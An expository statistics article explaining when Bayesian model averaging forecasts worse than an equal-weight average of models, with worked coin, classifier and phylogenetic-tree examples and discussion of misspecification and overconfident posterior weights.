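# When Bayesian model averaging predicts worse than a simple average of models

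## What Bayesian model averaging does and when it is optimal

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) combines the predictions of several models into one weighted average. An analyst who has fitted six regressions to the same data, for example, can use BMA to combine their forecasts instead of picking one. Each model's weight is the probability, given the data, that this model generated the data. A simple average gives every model the same weight. Under assumptions that can be stated exactly, no forecast has a better expected score than BMA. In practice, though, the simple average often predicts better, and explaining why requires knowing those assumptions.

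### The weights

The candidate models $M_1, \dots, M_K$ form the model list. The observed data are $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$, and $\tilde y$ is the next observation, which we want to predict. Each model $M_k$ has parameters $\theta_k$ and a prior, which is a probability distribution over the parameter values before any data are seen. Bayes' rule uses the data to update the prior to a posterior. Averaging a model's forecasts over its posterior gives its predictive distribution, $p(\tilde y \mid y, M_k)$. These steps fit each model separately and do not compare the models.

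The comparison runs through the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under a model, averaged over the prior on its parameters:

$$p(y \mid M_k) = \int p(y \mid \theta_k, M_k)\, p(\theta_k \mid M_k)\, d\theta_k .$$

The average is over the prior, so a model with a good fit at one parameter setting and poor fits everywhere else has a low marginal likelihood. Multiplying by the model's own prior probability $p(M_k)$, and rescaling so that the results sum to one, gives its posterior weight:

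$$p(M_k \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid M_k)\, p(M_k)}{\sum_{l} p(y \mid M_l)\, p(M_l)} .$$

The BMA prediction and the equal-weight average then differ only in what stands in front of each model's forecast:

$$p_{\text{BMA}}(\tilde y \mid y) = \sum_k p(M_k \mid y)\, p(\tilde y \mid y, M_k), \qquad p_{\text{eq}}(\tilde y \mid y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k p(\tilde y \mid y, M_k).$$

When the models are classifiers that each predict one class, the equal-weight average amounts to an unweighted vote. It uses the data to fit each model but not to compare the models.

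A coin example shows the arithmetic. Under model A, the coin is fair. Under model B, its probability of heads is unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. Each model has a prior probability of one half, and the coin lands heads four times in a row.

| | A: fair coin | B: unknown bias |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal likelihood of four heads | 1/16 | 1/5 |
| Posterior weight | 5/21 ≈ 0.24 | 16/21 ≈ 0.76 |
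| Probability of heads on the next toss | 1/2 | 5/6 |

The chance of another head is 0.24 × 0.5 + 0.76 × 0.833, or about 0.754, under BMA and 0.667 under the equal-weight average.

The 1/5 for model B can also be calculated one toss at a time. B's probability of heads is 1/2 before any toss, 2/3 after one head, then 3/4, then 4/5, and the product of these is 1/5. A marginal likelihood is always such a product, so it measures how well the model predicted each observation from the ones before it.

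### Scoring a forecast

Comparing forecasts requires a score. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what then happened, and higher is better. If the next toss is a head, BMA's log score is ln 0.754 = −0.28; if it is a tail, the score is ln 0.246 = −1.40. The log score is proper, meaning that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities cannot raise the expected score by announcing different ones. It is also local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Bernardo and Smith argued for the log score in their textbook *Bayesian Theory* (1994) on the ground that no other proper score is local. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) repeats this argument to defend Bayesian updating in general.

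KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the average loss in log score from predicting with one distribution $q$ when another, $p$, is true:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p, q) = \sum_{\tilde y} p(\tilde y) \log \frac{p(\tilde y)}{q(\tilde y)} .$$

$\mathrm{KL}(p,q)$ is never negative, and it is zero only when $q$ and $p$ are the same. This follows from $\log x \le x - 1$, which gives $-\mathrm{KL}(p,q) = \sum p \log(q/p) \le \sum p\,(q/p - 1) \le 1 - 1 = 0$.

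### The optimality result

Suppose a model is drawn at random from the list with the prior probabilities $p(M_k)$, its parameters are drawn from its prior, and it then generates both the observed data $y$ and the next observation $\tilde y$. Then the expected log score of BMA is at least as high as that of any forecast $q(\tilde y \mid y)$ that uses only $y$, such as a single model, an equal-weight average or a neural network. It is strictly higher unless the two forecasts coincide.

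By Bayes' rule, the probability that the draw picked $M_k$, given $y$, is exactly the posterior weight $p(M_k \mid y)$. If it picked $M_k$, then $\tilde y$ follows $p(\tilde y \mid y, M_k)$. Weighting these distributions by the posterior weights and summing over the models gives the BMA formula, so in this set-up the BMA prediction is the true distribution of $\tilde y$ given $y$. The expected shortfall of $q$ is therefore $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{BMA}}, q)$, which cannot be negative. This holds for each possible $y$, and so also on average over $y$.

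After the coin lands heads four times, the expected log score on the next toss is −0.558 for BMA and −0.576 for the equal-weight average, so BMA scores 0.018 higher.

Only the last inequality in the argument is specific to the log score, and every proper score has its own inequality that can replace it. *On the Quantification of Model Uncertainty* (Kaplan, 2021), a review for psychometricians, shows that the best point forecast under squared error is the posterior-weighted mean of the models' forecasts. In classification, if all mistakes count equally, the best choice is the class with the highest BMA probability.

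Kaplan also repeats a warning about keeping only the model with the most weight. With two models, that model's forecast is always the closer one to the BMA prediction, but with three it may not be the closest. If the weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and the forecasts are 0, 1 and 0.9, BMA predicts 0.57, and the forecast of the model with the most weight is the furthest from it.

### What the result assumes

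The set-up contains three assumptions, and a forecaster can violate any of them without noticing.

The expected score is an average over the prior, which is easy to overlook. *Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2018) states that BMA is optimal for performance averaged over the joint prior distribution of the models and their parameters. It need not be optimal for each possible truth. Suppose the coin that landed heads four times was fair. Then the equal-weight average, which stayed closer to one half, has the higher expected log score on the next toss, by 0.090. If model B generated the data, BMA is ahead by 0.052 on average. Weighting these differences by 5/21 and 16/21 gives the 0.018 in BMA's favour. Only one truth applies to an analyst's data set, and the equal-weight average may well forecast better under it even when every assumption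 is correct.

The priors also have to be correct, both the prior over models and the prior over parameters inside each model. A parameter prior can greatly change a model's weight while barely changing its estimates. Yao and colleagues give the example of a parameter with a normal prior centred on 0 with a scale of 10, where the data place the estimate between −1 and 1. The prior is nearly flat over that range, so a scale of 100 or 1,000 would leave the model's estimates almost unchanged. But the wider prior spreads its probability over values that the data rule out, so the model's posterior probability falls by a factor of roughly 10 or 100. A model that shared the weight equally with one rival at scale 10 would have about 9 percent at scale 100, while the predictions of an equal-weight average of the two models would barely change.

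Finally, the process that generated the data has to be one of the models on the list. Bernardo and Smith's standard terms distinguish three cases. In the M-closed case, the true process is on the list, although nobody knows which model it is. In the M-complete case, the true process is not on the list, but the analyst has a fuller model that expresses what they believe, and uses the listed models because they are easier to compute or explain. For example, an engineer might trust a simulation that takes a week to run but use two quick formulas day to day. In the M-open case, the analyst knows that the true process is not on the list and cannot write it down because they lack the time, expertise or computing power. Most forecasting of economies, patients or elections is M-open.

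When the truth is not on the list, every listed model is misspecified, meaning that no parameter values make it reproduce the process that generated the data. The proof that BMA is optimal then fails at its first step. Bayes' rule still yields weights that sum to one, because the formula divides by a total over the listed models only, but the weights are no longer probabilities of anything that could have happened. Someone who believes the list and the priors would still consider BMA the best forecast, but it may not predict the data best. Yao and colleagues call BMA appropriate for the M-closed case and flawed in the M-open one, where with enough data it settles on the single listed model nearest to the truth in KL divergence. As Jewson points out, more data do not correct misspecification, although they do reduce the influence of the prior on a model's parameters.

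According to Jewson, the assumptions behind Bayesian updating almost never hold exactly in practice. Nuclear TALENT's teaching notes for nuclear physicists, *Bayesian model averaging*, say that no model in the field represents reality exactly, and warn that BMA can mislead when no perfect model is among the candidates. BMA may still do little harm when a candidate is close to the true model, but the theorem alone is not enough reason to prefer posterior weights to equal ones.

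BMA also has a weaker guarantee that needs no assumption about how the data were generated. Suppose BMA forecasts the observations one at a time, updating its weights after each. Its total log score is the logarithm of $\sum_k p(M_k)\, p(y \mid M_k)$, and a sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them. So with equal prior probabilities, BMA's total log score can fall below that of the best single model on the list by at most $\log K$, however long the series. In the example of four heads, the limit is 0.69 and BMA falls short of model B by 0.42. The limit doesn't apply to comparisons with other averages of the same models, which can score higher than every individual model.

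### Why statisticians and machine-learning researchers expected it to win

At the start of the 1990s, the usual alternative to BMA was to choose one model. In *Model Selection and Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Graphical Models*, Madigan and Raftery (1991) described how analysts usually did this for tables of categorical data. They added and deleted terms by significance tests until one model was left, then drew conclusions as though it had been the only candidate. This understates the uncertainty, sometimes badly. Madigan and Raftery called averaging by posterior weight a "panacea" in principle for this problem.

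They saw a practical obstacle to full BMA. With only 10 variables, there are about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ models of one of the two kinds they studied, and the integral for each marginal likelihood can have many dimensions. They also could not count on a few models to hold nearly all the weight, because the very many models with tiny posterior probabilities typically added up to a substantial share. They proposed departing from full BMA by dropping any model whose posterior probability was less than one-twentieth of the best model's, along with any model that had a simpler and more probable version on the list.

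Machine learning researchers came to the same idea through decision trees, which classify a case by a sequence of tests on its attributes. Wray Buntine's 1990 doctoral thesis developed a Bayesian theory of learning these trees, and Buntine (1991), in *Learning Classification Trees*, reported experiments on 12 data sets, each with 20 random splits into training and test cases. The competing methods were reimplementations of CART and C4, the leading tree programs of the time, and a method that picks the tree giving the shortest encoding of the data. Averaging many trees by posterior weight, with a prior that did not favour small trees, was the only approach that consistently predicted best, and its gains in accuracy often reached 2 percent. Its results were also less sensitive to the choice of prior than those from the single most probable tree.

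Buntine gave two cautions about the advantage of averaging. It shrank as the training samples grew, until CART and C4 were comparable. Averaging also combined more than one tree, which in effect enlarged the set of models and might account for some of the gain. The experiments included an equal-weight average of five trees, but Buntine grew these trees at random so that more probable trees came up more often. Equal weights on such a sample approximate the posterior-weighted sum, unlike equal weights on a fixed list of models.

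In the standard tutorial on BMA, *Bayesian model averaging*, Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999) argued that selecting one model leads to over-confident inferences and to decisions that are riskier than people think. BMA improved out-of-sample prediction in each of their examples, but David Draper, in a published comment, thought one of these gains oversold. Among patients with liver cirrhosis, 81 percent of those BMA placed in the high-risk group had died, compared with 75 percent for stepwise selection and 72 percent for the single most probable model. Each figure had a standard error of 5 to 6 points. Draper called this "hardly a rousing victory for BMA" and suggested that the gain from averaging should be small wherever observations far outnumber predictors.

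That comparison, like much of the early evidence, tested BMA against choosing a single model. Many kinds of average can beat a single model. Le and Clarke (2022), in *Model Averaging Is Asymptotically Better Than Model Selection For Prediction*, found conditions under which six averaging methods, including BMA, do at least as well as any of their components as the data grow. The belief that BMA should also beat other averages rested much more heavily on the theorem, which people often quoted without its conditions. Domingos (1997), in *Bayesian Model Averaging in Rule Induction*, wrote that BMA "can be seen as the optimal approach to any induction task".

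Bagging offered a way to test this. The method, which Leo Breiman published in 1996, trains copies of one learning algorithm on resampled versions of the training data and combines them by equal vote. Each version has as many examples as the original, drawn with replacement, so it includes about 63 percent of the original examples. Bagging often cut the error of decision trees substantially without using posterior weights. In a second 1997 paper, *Why Does Bagging Work?*, Domingos considered the explanation that bagging works because it comes closer to the BMA sum than a single tree does. On this account, a sensible learning algorithm produces a tree with high posterior probability each time it runs, so the resampled trees are a sample of the terms with the most weight in the sum. Replacing the equal votes with the trees' posterior weights should then lower the error further.

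## How posterior weights concentrate on one model

As data accumulate, the posterior weight of one model on a fixed list tends to 1 and the other weights tend to 0, except in the rare case that two models tie exactly. BMA therefore ends up forecasting with a single model, even when every model on the list is false. This happens because each new observation multiplies the ratio between two weights, so a small but steady advantage soon becomes very large.

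### The ratio of two weights

Suppose that two models have no free parameters, so that $M_1$ and $M_2$ give fixed probabilities $p_1(y)$ and $p_2(y)$ to each outcome. If the observations are independent, each marginal likelihood is a product with one factor per observation, and the logarithm of the ratio of the weights is a sum:

$$\log \frac{p(M_1 \mid y)}{p(M_2 \mid y)} = \log \frac{p(M_1)}{p(M_2)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{p_1(y_i)}{p_2(y_i)} .$$

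Let $p^*$ be the process that generates the data. The average size of one term in the sum is then

$$\sum_{y} p^*(y) \log \frac{p_1(y)}{p_2(y)} = \mathrm{KL}(p^*, p_2) - \mathrm{KL}(p^*, p_1),$$

because $\log p^*$ appears in both divergences and cancels. Call this difference $\Delta$. If $M_1$ is closer to the truth, $\Delta$ is positive, the sum rises by $\Delta$ per observation on average, and the ratio of the weights grows roughly as $e^{n\Delta}$. Chance variation in the sum grows only as $\sqrt n$, so the trend eventually swamps it.

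If a coin lands heads 57 percent of the time, two models that put the probability of heads at 50 and 60 percent are both false. Their KL divergences from the truth are 0.0098 and 0.0019, so the log posterior odds shift toward the 60 percent model by about 0.008 per toss on average.

| Tosses | Average log ratio | Standard deviation | Weight ratio at the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
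| 1,000 | 8.0 | 6.3 | 2,900 |
| 10,000 | 80 | 20 | 4 × 10³⁴ |

Luck can easily put the 50 percent model ahead after 100 tosses, but almost never after 10,000. The prior probabilities only add a constant to the log ratio, so starting with odds of 1,000 to 1 on the 50 percent model would delay the outcome by about 870 tosses.

BMA therefore ends up forecasting heads with probability 0.60 and loses 0.0019 per toss in expected log score compared with forecasting the true probability. An equal-weight average of the two models forecasts 0.55 and loses 0.0008.

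### What extra parameters cost

Most models have parameters to estimate, and their marginal likelihoods are integrals. Chib and Kuffner (2016), in *Bayes Factor Consistency*, avoid the integral by rearranging Bayes' rule. For any parameter value $\theta$,

$$p(y \mid M_k) = \frac{p(y \mid \theta, M_k)\; p(\theta \mid M_k)}{p(\theta \mid y, M_k)} .$$

At the best-fitting value $\hat\theta$, the three parts behave differently as $n$ grows. The logarithm of the likelihood is a sum over observations, as before. The prior density at $\hat\theta$ settles to a constant. The posterior density keeps rising, because the posterior narrows in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ along each parameter and must still integrate to one. With $d$ parameters its peak grows as $n^{d/2}$, and since it stands in the denominator, it lowers the marginal likelihood:

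$$\log p(y \mid M_k) = \log p(y \mid \hat\theta, M_k) - \frac{d}{2} \log n + \text{terms that stay bounded}.$$

Dropping the bounded terms gives the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard way to approximate the weights. *Nonasymptotic Laplace approximation under model misspecification* (2020) derives bounds on the marginal likelihood of misspecified models that contain the same $-\tfrac{d}{2}\log n$ penalty, so the penalty doesn't depend on the model being true.

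The log ratio of two weights therefore has a part proportional to $n$, which reflects the difference in KL divergence, and a part proportional to $\log n$, which reflects the difference in size. For a model with parameters, the divergence is taken at the parameter value closest to the truth. *A New Look at Bayesian Testing* (Datta, Polson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a theorem by the statistician Philip Dawid on how these parts arise. If a model cannot reproduce the true distribution, its log marginal likelihood falls below the log of the data's true probability by an amount that grows in proportion to $n$. If it can, the gap grows only as $\tfrac{d}{2}\log n$.

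The fair-coin model A and the unknown-bias model B from the earlier example show both rates. If the coin lands heads 57 percent of the time, only B can match it. With 57 heads in 100 tosses, A has three times B's weight because the penalty for B's extra parameter exceeds B's gain in fit. With 570 heads in 1,000 tosses, B has about 730 times A's weight, and with 5,700 in 10,000 it has more than 10⁴⁰ times A's weight.

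If the coin is fair, both models contain the truth, since B allows a bias of one half. The part proportional to $n$ disappears, and only the penalty favors A. With exactly half the tosses heads, the odds favor A by 8 to 1 after 100 tosses, 80 to 1 after 10,000 and 800 to 1 after a million. The weight concentrates on A slowly. This is harmless because B's estimate of the bias is by then almost exactly one half, so the two forecasts hardly differ.

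Datta and colleagues also calculate that a model with one extra parameter gets more posterior weight than the simpler model once the estimate lies more than roughly $\sqrt{\log n}$ standard errors from the simpler model's value. For 1,000 coin tosses, their formula gives the two models equal weight at about 540 heads. A conventional significance test at the 5 percent level would already reject the fair coin at 531.

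### Berk's limit

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied how a posterior distribution behaves as data accumulate when the model is false. Under certain conditions, the posterior probability concentrates on a set that Berk called the asymptotic carrier. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) describes this as the set of candidates with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. If the truth is among the candidates, the set contains only the truth. Otherwise it can contain several points, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior never settles down among them.

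A list of models is a special case in which the unknown parameter is the model's index. In *The Bayesian Way*, Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025) consider a finite list of models without free parameters. If every model has positive prior probability and a finite KL divergence from the truth, and one model is strictly the closest, that model's posterior probability tends to 1, whether or not the truth is on the list.

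Similar results hold for models with parameters. Chib and Kuffner report a theorem by Walker and colleagues (2004) that the Bayes factor, the ratio of two marginal likelihoods, grows without limit in favour of the model whose prior reaches closer to the truth, even if neither model contains the truth. *A Short Note on Almost Sure Convergence of Bayes Factors* (2017) states that this growth is exponential in $n$, and that the closest model is also favoured in a countably infinite list, as long as some model attains the smallest divergence. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves that posteriors also concentrate near the KL-closest points in models with infinitely many parameters.

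Exact ties are the main exception. If the coin landed heads about 55.03 percent of the time, the 50 and 60 percent models would be equally far from the truth. The log ratio of their weights would fluctuate more and more widely without a trend, so at most large sample sizes one model would hold nearly all the weight, but not always the same one. Reichelt, Ong and Rainforth (2024), in *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support*, treat such exceptions as edge cases, but add that when all the models are false, the favored model can change with a new data set from the same source.

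The size of the gap between models affects only how fast the weight concentrates. A model that is better by 0.0001 per observation still ends up with all the weight, but it needs about a thousand times as much data as one that is better by 0.1. A weight near 1 is thus evidence that a model is the closest to the truth of those on the list, but it may still be far from the truth, and a rival may be almost as good.

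### Classifiers with noisy labels

A classifier that outputs only a class gives no probability to the data, so computing its posterior weight requires an extra assumption. The usual one is uniform label noise: the classifier's rule is correct, but noise replaces each label with a wrong one with probability $e$. A correct prediction then contributes a factor $1-e$ and a mistake contributes a factor $e$. A classifier with $s$ correct answers out of $n$ has the posterior weight

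$$p(M_k \mid y) \propto p(M_k)\,(1-e)^{s}\, e^{\,n-s} .$$

Monteith, Carroll and colleagues (2011), in *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination*, applied this formula to two classifiers that get 95 and 94 of 100 examples right, using each one's own error rate as $e$:

$$0.95^{95} \times 0.05^{5} \approx 2.39 \times 10^{-9}, \qquad 0.94^{94} \times 0.06^{6} \approx 1.39 \times 10^{-10}.$$

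With one more correct answer, the better classifier gets about 17 times the weight of the other. The reason is easier to see if both classifiers have the same noise rate $e$. The common factors then cancel, and the ratio of the weights is $((1-e)/e)$ raised to the difference in correct answers. With $e = 0.055$, midway between the two error rates, one extra correct answer multiplies the ratio by 0.945/0.055, or 17.2.

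With 1,000 examples and the same accuracies of 95 and 94 percent, the better classifier has ten more correct answers, and the ratio becomes 17.2¹⁰, about 2 × 10¹². The better classifier is still one percentage point more accurate, and an equal vote would still give the two classifiers equal weight.

The posterior weights of less accurate classifiers diverge more slowly, because each mistake lowers the likelihood by less when the noise rate is higher. With accuracies of 75 and 74 percent, the ratio of the weights is only 2.9 after 100 examples but about 45,000 after 1,000.

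The ratio depends only on how many more examples one classifier gets right than the other, so examples that both get right or both get wrong have no effect. If the classifiers with 95 and 94 correct answers never miss the same example, the first alone is right on six examples and the second alone on five, yet the weights differ by a factor of 17. This near-even split is strong evidence under the assumption of independent label noise around one correct rule.

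### The effective number of models

A list of weights is easier to judge with a single measure of how spread out they are. The effective number of models is

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_k w_k^2},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of model $k$. It equals $K$ for $K$ equal weights and 1 when one model has all the weight. Weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give 2, and weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.22.

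Suppose ten classifiers get 95, 94, and so on down to 86 out of 100 examples right, with equal prior probabilities and a shared noise rate of 0.055. Each has about 1/17 of the posterior weight of the next better one. The best holds 94 percent of the total weight, and the effective number of models is 1.12. The table keeps the accuracies and the noise rate fixed and changes only the number of examples. At the smaller sizes the counts of correct answers are fractions, but the formula still applies.

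| Examples | Weight of best ÷ weight of next | Weight of best | Effective number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 0.26 | 6.3 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 0.44 | 3.6 |
| 50 | 4.1 | 0.76 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.12 |
| 200 | 295 | 0.997 | 1.007 |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10¹² | almost exactly 1 | 1.000 |

The effective number passes 2 at about 39 examples. An equal vote has an effective number of 10 at every sample size.

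The measure depends only on the weights, not on what the models predict. Two identical copies of one classifier would have an effective number of 2, although averaging them changes nothing. A low effective number therefore means that BMA is close to using one model, but the average may differ little from its members even when the number is high.

A long list of models can delay concentration. Madigan and Raftery found that very many improbable models could together hold a substantial share of the weight. This fits with Berk's limit because that share shrinks as observations accumulate. If $K$ models each fall behind the best by $\Delta$ per observation, their combined weight after $n$ observations is about $K e^{-n\Delta}$ times the best model's, so the best model dominates only after about $(\log K)/\Delta$ observations. For the 4.2 × 10¹⁸ models in their example and a gap of 0.028, the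 same as between the 95 and 94 percent classifiers, that would take roughly 1,500 observations. Doubling the number of models would add only about 25.

### How the width of the prior shifts the weights

The rearranged Bayes' rule above also explains the example from Yao and colleagues, in which a tenfold wider prior cut a model's posterior probability by a factor of about ten. The marginal likelihood is proportional to the prior density at the best-fitting value, and a normal prior with scale $\tau$ has a density of about $0.4/\tau$ near its centre. Widening nearly flat priors on three parameters tenfold therefore divides the marginal likelihood by about 1,000. For one parameter, a tenfold wider prior lowers the log marginal likelihood by as much as the $\tfrac12 \log n$ penalty grows when the sample becomes 100 times larger.

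Two models describe 1,000 measurements with a known standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.095, three standard errors above zero. One model fixes the true mean at zero, and the other estimates it using a normal prior centred on zero. The two models have equal prior probability.

| Scale of the prior | Estimate of the mean | Weight of the model that estimates it | BMA forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
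| 1 | 0.095 | 0.74 | 0.070 |
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.22 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.03 | 0.003 |

The estimate is the same to three decimals in every row, but the BMA forecast falls by a factor of more than 25. An analyst who picks a scale of 100 to stay neutral about the mean in effect puts 97 percent of the weight on a mean of zero. As the prior widens without limit, the weight of the larger model goes to zero whatever the data. This is why Chib and Kuffner consider only proper priors, whose total probability is one.

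With enough data, the fit outweighs the prior, because the prior's width adds only a constant to the log ratio while the difference in fit grows with $n$. If the average stays at 0.095 over 4,000 measurements, it is six standard errors from zero, and the model that estimates the mean has more than 99.9 percent of the weight in all three rows. With the prior scale of 100, almost all the weight shifts from the model that fixes the mean at zero to the one that estimates it, even though the estimate stays the same.

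## Checking whether the favoured model has earned its weight

If one of the candidate models generated the data, a posterior weight of 0.99 is strong evidence for the model that receives it. Suppose $M_2$ generated the data. The ratio $p(y \mid M_1)/p(y \mid M_2)$ then has an average of exactly 1 over the data sets that $M_2$ could produce, because weighting each ratio by $p(y \mid M_2)$ cancels the denominator and leaves the sum of $p(y \mid M_1)$, which is 1. A positive quantity with an average of 1 can reach 99 in at most one data set out of 99, so with equal prior probabilities the false model gets 99 percent of the weight at most about one time in a hundred. If none of the candidates generated the data, this limit doesn't hold, and a model can get 99 percent of the weight by chance far more often.

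### Two wrong models and a random winner

Suppose each observation comes from N(−2, 1) or N(2, 1), the normal distributions with means −2 and 2 and variance 1, with a fair coin deciding which. The model list holds the two normals singly, with equal prior probabilities. Both models are false, and they are equally far from the truth. One observation $y$ shifts the log ratio of their weights by

$$\log \frac{p_1(y)}{p_2(y)} = \frac{(y+2)^2 - (y-2)^2}{2} = 4y,$$

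where $M_1$ is the model with mean 2. After $n$ observations the log ratio is four times their sum. The observations average zero and have variance 5 (1 from the spread around each mean and 4 from the distance of the means from zero), so the log ratio has no trend and a standard deviation of $4\sqrt{5n}$, or about $8.9\sqrt n$.

| Observations | Standard deviation of the log ratio | Data sets in which one model has over 99% of the weight |
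|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.9 | 80% |
| 10 | 28 | 87% |
| 100 | 89 | 96% |
| 10,000 | 894 | 99.6% |

With 100 observations, the log ratio is more than 60 from zero in half of all data sets, which means odds of more than 10²⁶ to 1 for one model. Which model is favoured depends only on whether the sum of the observations is positive or negative. A second sample from the same source would favour the other model half the time.

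The equal-weight average of the two models is the distribution that generated the data. The expected log score of $M_1$ alone is −0.92 minus half the average of $(y-2)^2$, or −5.42. The equal-weight average gives each observation at least half the density given by the normal it came from, so its expected score is at least −1.42 − ln 2, or −2.11. BMA's loss, measured by the difference between these scores, is therefore at least 3.3 nats per observation (a nat is the unit of log score when the logarithm is natural).

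The result does not depend on an exact tie. If 51 percent of the observations come from the normal at 2, that model is closer and its log odds rise by an average of 0.16 per observation. After about 12,500 observations, the expected log odds reach twice their standard deviation, and from then on BMA nearly always picks the closer model. That model still scores more than 3.2 nats per observation below the equal-weight average.

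### Error rates of 20 and 19.99 percent

Minka (2002) remarked in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* that BMA will eventually put all its weight on the better of two classifiers, even if their error rates are 20 and 19.99 percent. The label-noise formula from the previous section shows how the weights behave before that point.

Suppose two classifiers disagree on 10 percent of cases in a two-class problem, so exactly one of them is right in each disagreement. The better classifier is the one that is right in 5.005 percent of all cases, and the other is right in 4.995 percent. With a noise rate of 0.2, each extra correct answer multiplies the weight ratio by 0.8/0.2, or 4, which adds 1.386 to its logarithm. The better classifier's lead grows by an average of 0.0001 correct answers per example, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.1}$, or 0.316, per example.

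| Examples | Average log ratio | Standard deviation | Chance that the better classifier leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 0.02 | 5.0 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 44 | 51% |
| 1 million | 139 | 438 | 62% |
| 10 million | 1,386 | 1,386 | 84% |
| 40 million | 5,545 | 2,773 | 98% |

A log ratio of 5 gives a weight of 0.993. A ratio that large is typical after about 130 examples and takes a net lead of only three or four correct answers. Yet the better classifier does not lead reliably until about 10 million examples, and 40 million would be a safer figure. In between, BMA puts nearly all its weight on a classifier chosen almost at random.

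Picking the wrong one lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, but the effect on the probabilities is larger. When the models disagree, BMA gives 0.8 to the class its favoured model predicts, although that model is right only about half the time in these cases. BMA's expected log score on them is −0.92, compared with −0.69 for the equal-weight average, which gives each class one half. Over all cases, including the 90 percent where the two forecasts are the same, the equal-weight average scores about 0.022 nats per example higher.

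### Evolutionary trees that are equally wrong

Biologists met this problem in phylogenetics, the reconstruction of evolutionary trees from gene sequences, where the candidate models are the possible trees. The first Bayesian calculation of a tree's probability, for five species of great apes and 739 positions in their DNA, gave a biologically reasonable tree a posterior probability of 0.9999. Values near 100 percent later became so common that researchers began reporting only the lower ones. Some of the trees with very high probabilities must be wrong, because different assumptions about how sequences evolve can give conflicting trees for the same data, each with a very high probability.

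Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, worked out when this happens for pairs of models that are equally far from the truth. If the best versions of the two models are different distributions, the weight of the first goes to 0 in half of all large data sets and to 1 in the other half. They call this the ugly case, and it includes the two-normal example. If the best versions coincide, as when two models allow a bias in opposite directions and the true bias is zero, the weight varies from one data set to the next without settling at an extreme. This does little damage to forecasts, as with the two coin models that both contained the truth.

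Their simplest example is a fair coin with one model that puts the probability of heads at 0.4 and another at 0.6. After 1,000 tosses, the weights lie between 0.01 and 0.99 in only 27 percent of data sets, and after a million in fewer than 1 percent. (The equal-weight average forecasts 0.5, which is again the truth.)

Yang and Zhu then moved the first model to 0.42, closer to the truth. After 1,000 tosses, the worse model still had over 99 percent of the weight in 14.8 percent of data sets. This happened in more than 1 percent of data sets at every sample size from 36 to 11,611 tosses. They conclude that the method becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable. The problem arises only when the two models err in opposite directions. With models at 0.40 and 0.42 and a fair coin, the data consistently favour 0.42.

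For the trees, they simulated sequences in which some positions evolved faster than others, and analysed them with a standard model that assumes one rate for all positions. The first simulations used four species that had split at a single point, so the data held no information on which species were closest relatives. One of the three possible pairings nevertheless got over 99 percent of the weight in 8 percent of the shortest data sets and 97 percent of the longest. In the second simulations, one pairing was correct, but the branch separating the pairs was very short.

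| Sequence length | Data sets in which a wrong tree got over 99% of the weight |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 16.6% |
| 100,000 | 9.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% |

As the amount of data grew, the error became more than four times as common before it disappeared. An analyst with 10,000 positions could not tell from the weights alone that their sample size was in the range where the error is common.

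A competing explanation for extreme tree probabilities is that neighbouring positions in a sequence do not evolve independently, so models that assume they do overcount the evidence. Yang and Zhu reply that this should affect protein-coding genes more than the rest of the genome, and that the evidence points the other way. They also take seriously the defence that polarised weights are the analyst's error for leaving the true model off the list. That is a fair defence of Bayes' rule, but it is little help to a forecaster who cannot write down the true model.

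### When the log ratio varies most between samples

Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, looked for the same instability in published results. They first examined a comparison of nine versions of the Smets–Wouters model, which covers seven economic time series and which central banks use as a starting point for their own models. One version had 99 percent of the posterior weight. They resampled the data 1,000 times in blocks, to preserve the dependence between neighbouring quarters, and recalculated the weights. Some version got over 99 percent of the weight in 35 percent of the resamples, but the winner varied among five versions.

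The second was a brain-imaging study of how three regions interact when people hear speech. The published weights gave a probability of 1.00 that the sound signal entered through one region. When Oelrich and colleagues resampled the 25 subjects, a noticeable share of the resamples gave conclusive support to a different region.

To find the causes they derived the variance of the log Bayes factor for linear regression. When both models assume the same known noise variance $\sigma^2$ and the actual noise variance is $\sigma_*^2$, it is

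$$\mathrm{Var}(\log B_{12}) = \frac{\sigma_*^2}{\sigma^2}\,\frac{\lVert \hat\mu_1 - \hat\mu_2 \rVert^2}{\sigma^2} + \frac12\left(\frac{\sigma_*^2}{\sigma^2}\right)^{2} \lVert H_1 - H_2 \rVert_F^2 .$$

Here $\hat\mu_k$ is the vector of fitted values from model $k$'s closest approximation to the truth, so the first term measures how differently the two models approximate the truth. The second term contains $\lVert H_1 - H_2 \rVert_F^2$, which measures the flexibility that the models do not share. Both terms grow when the data are noisier than the models assume. The three conditions for overconfidence are therefore very different approximations, a lot of unshared flexibility, and models that understate the variability of the data.

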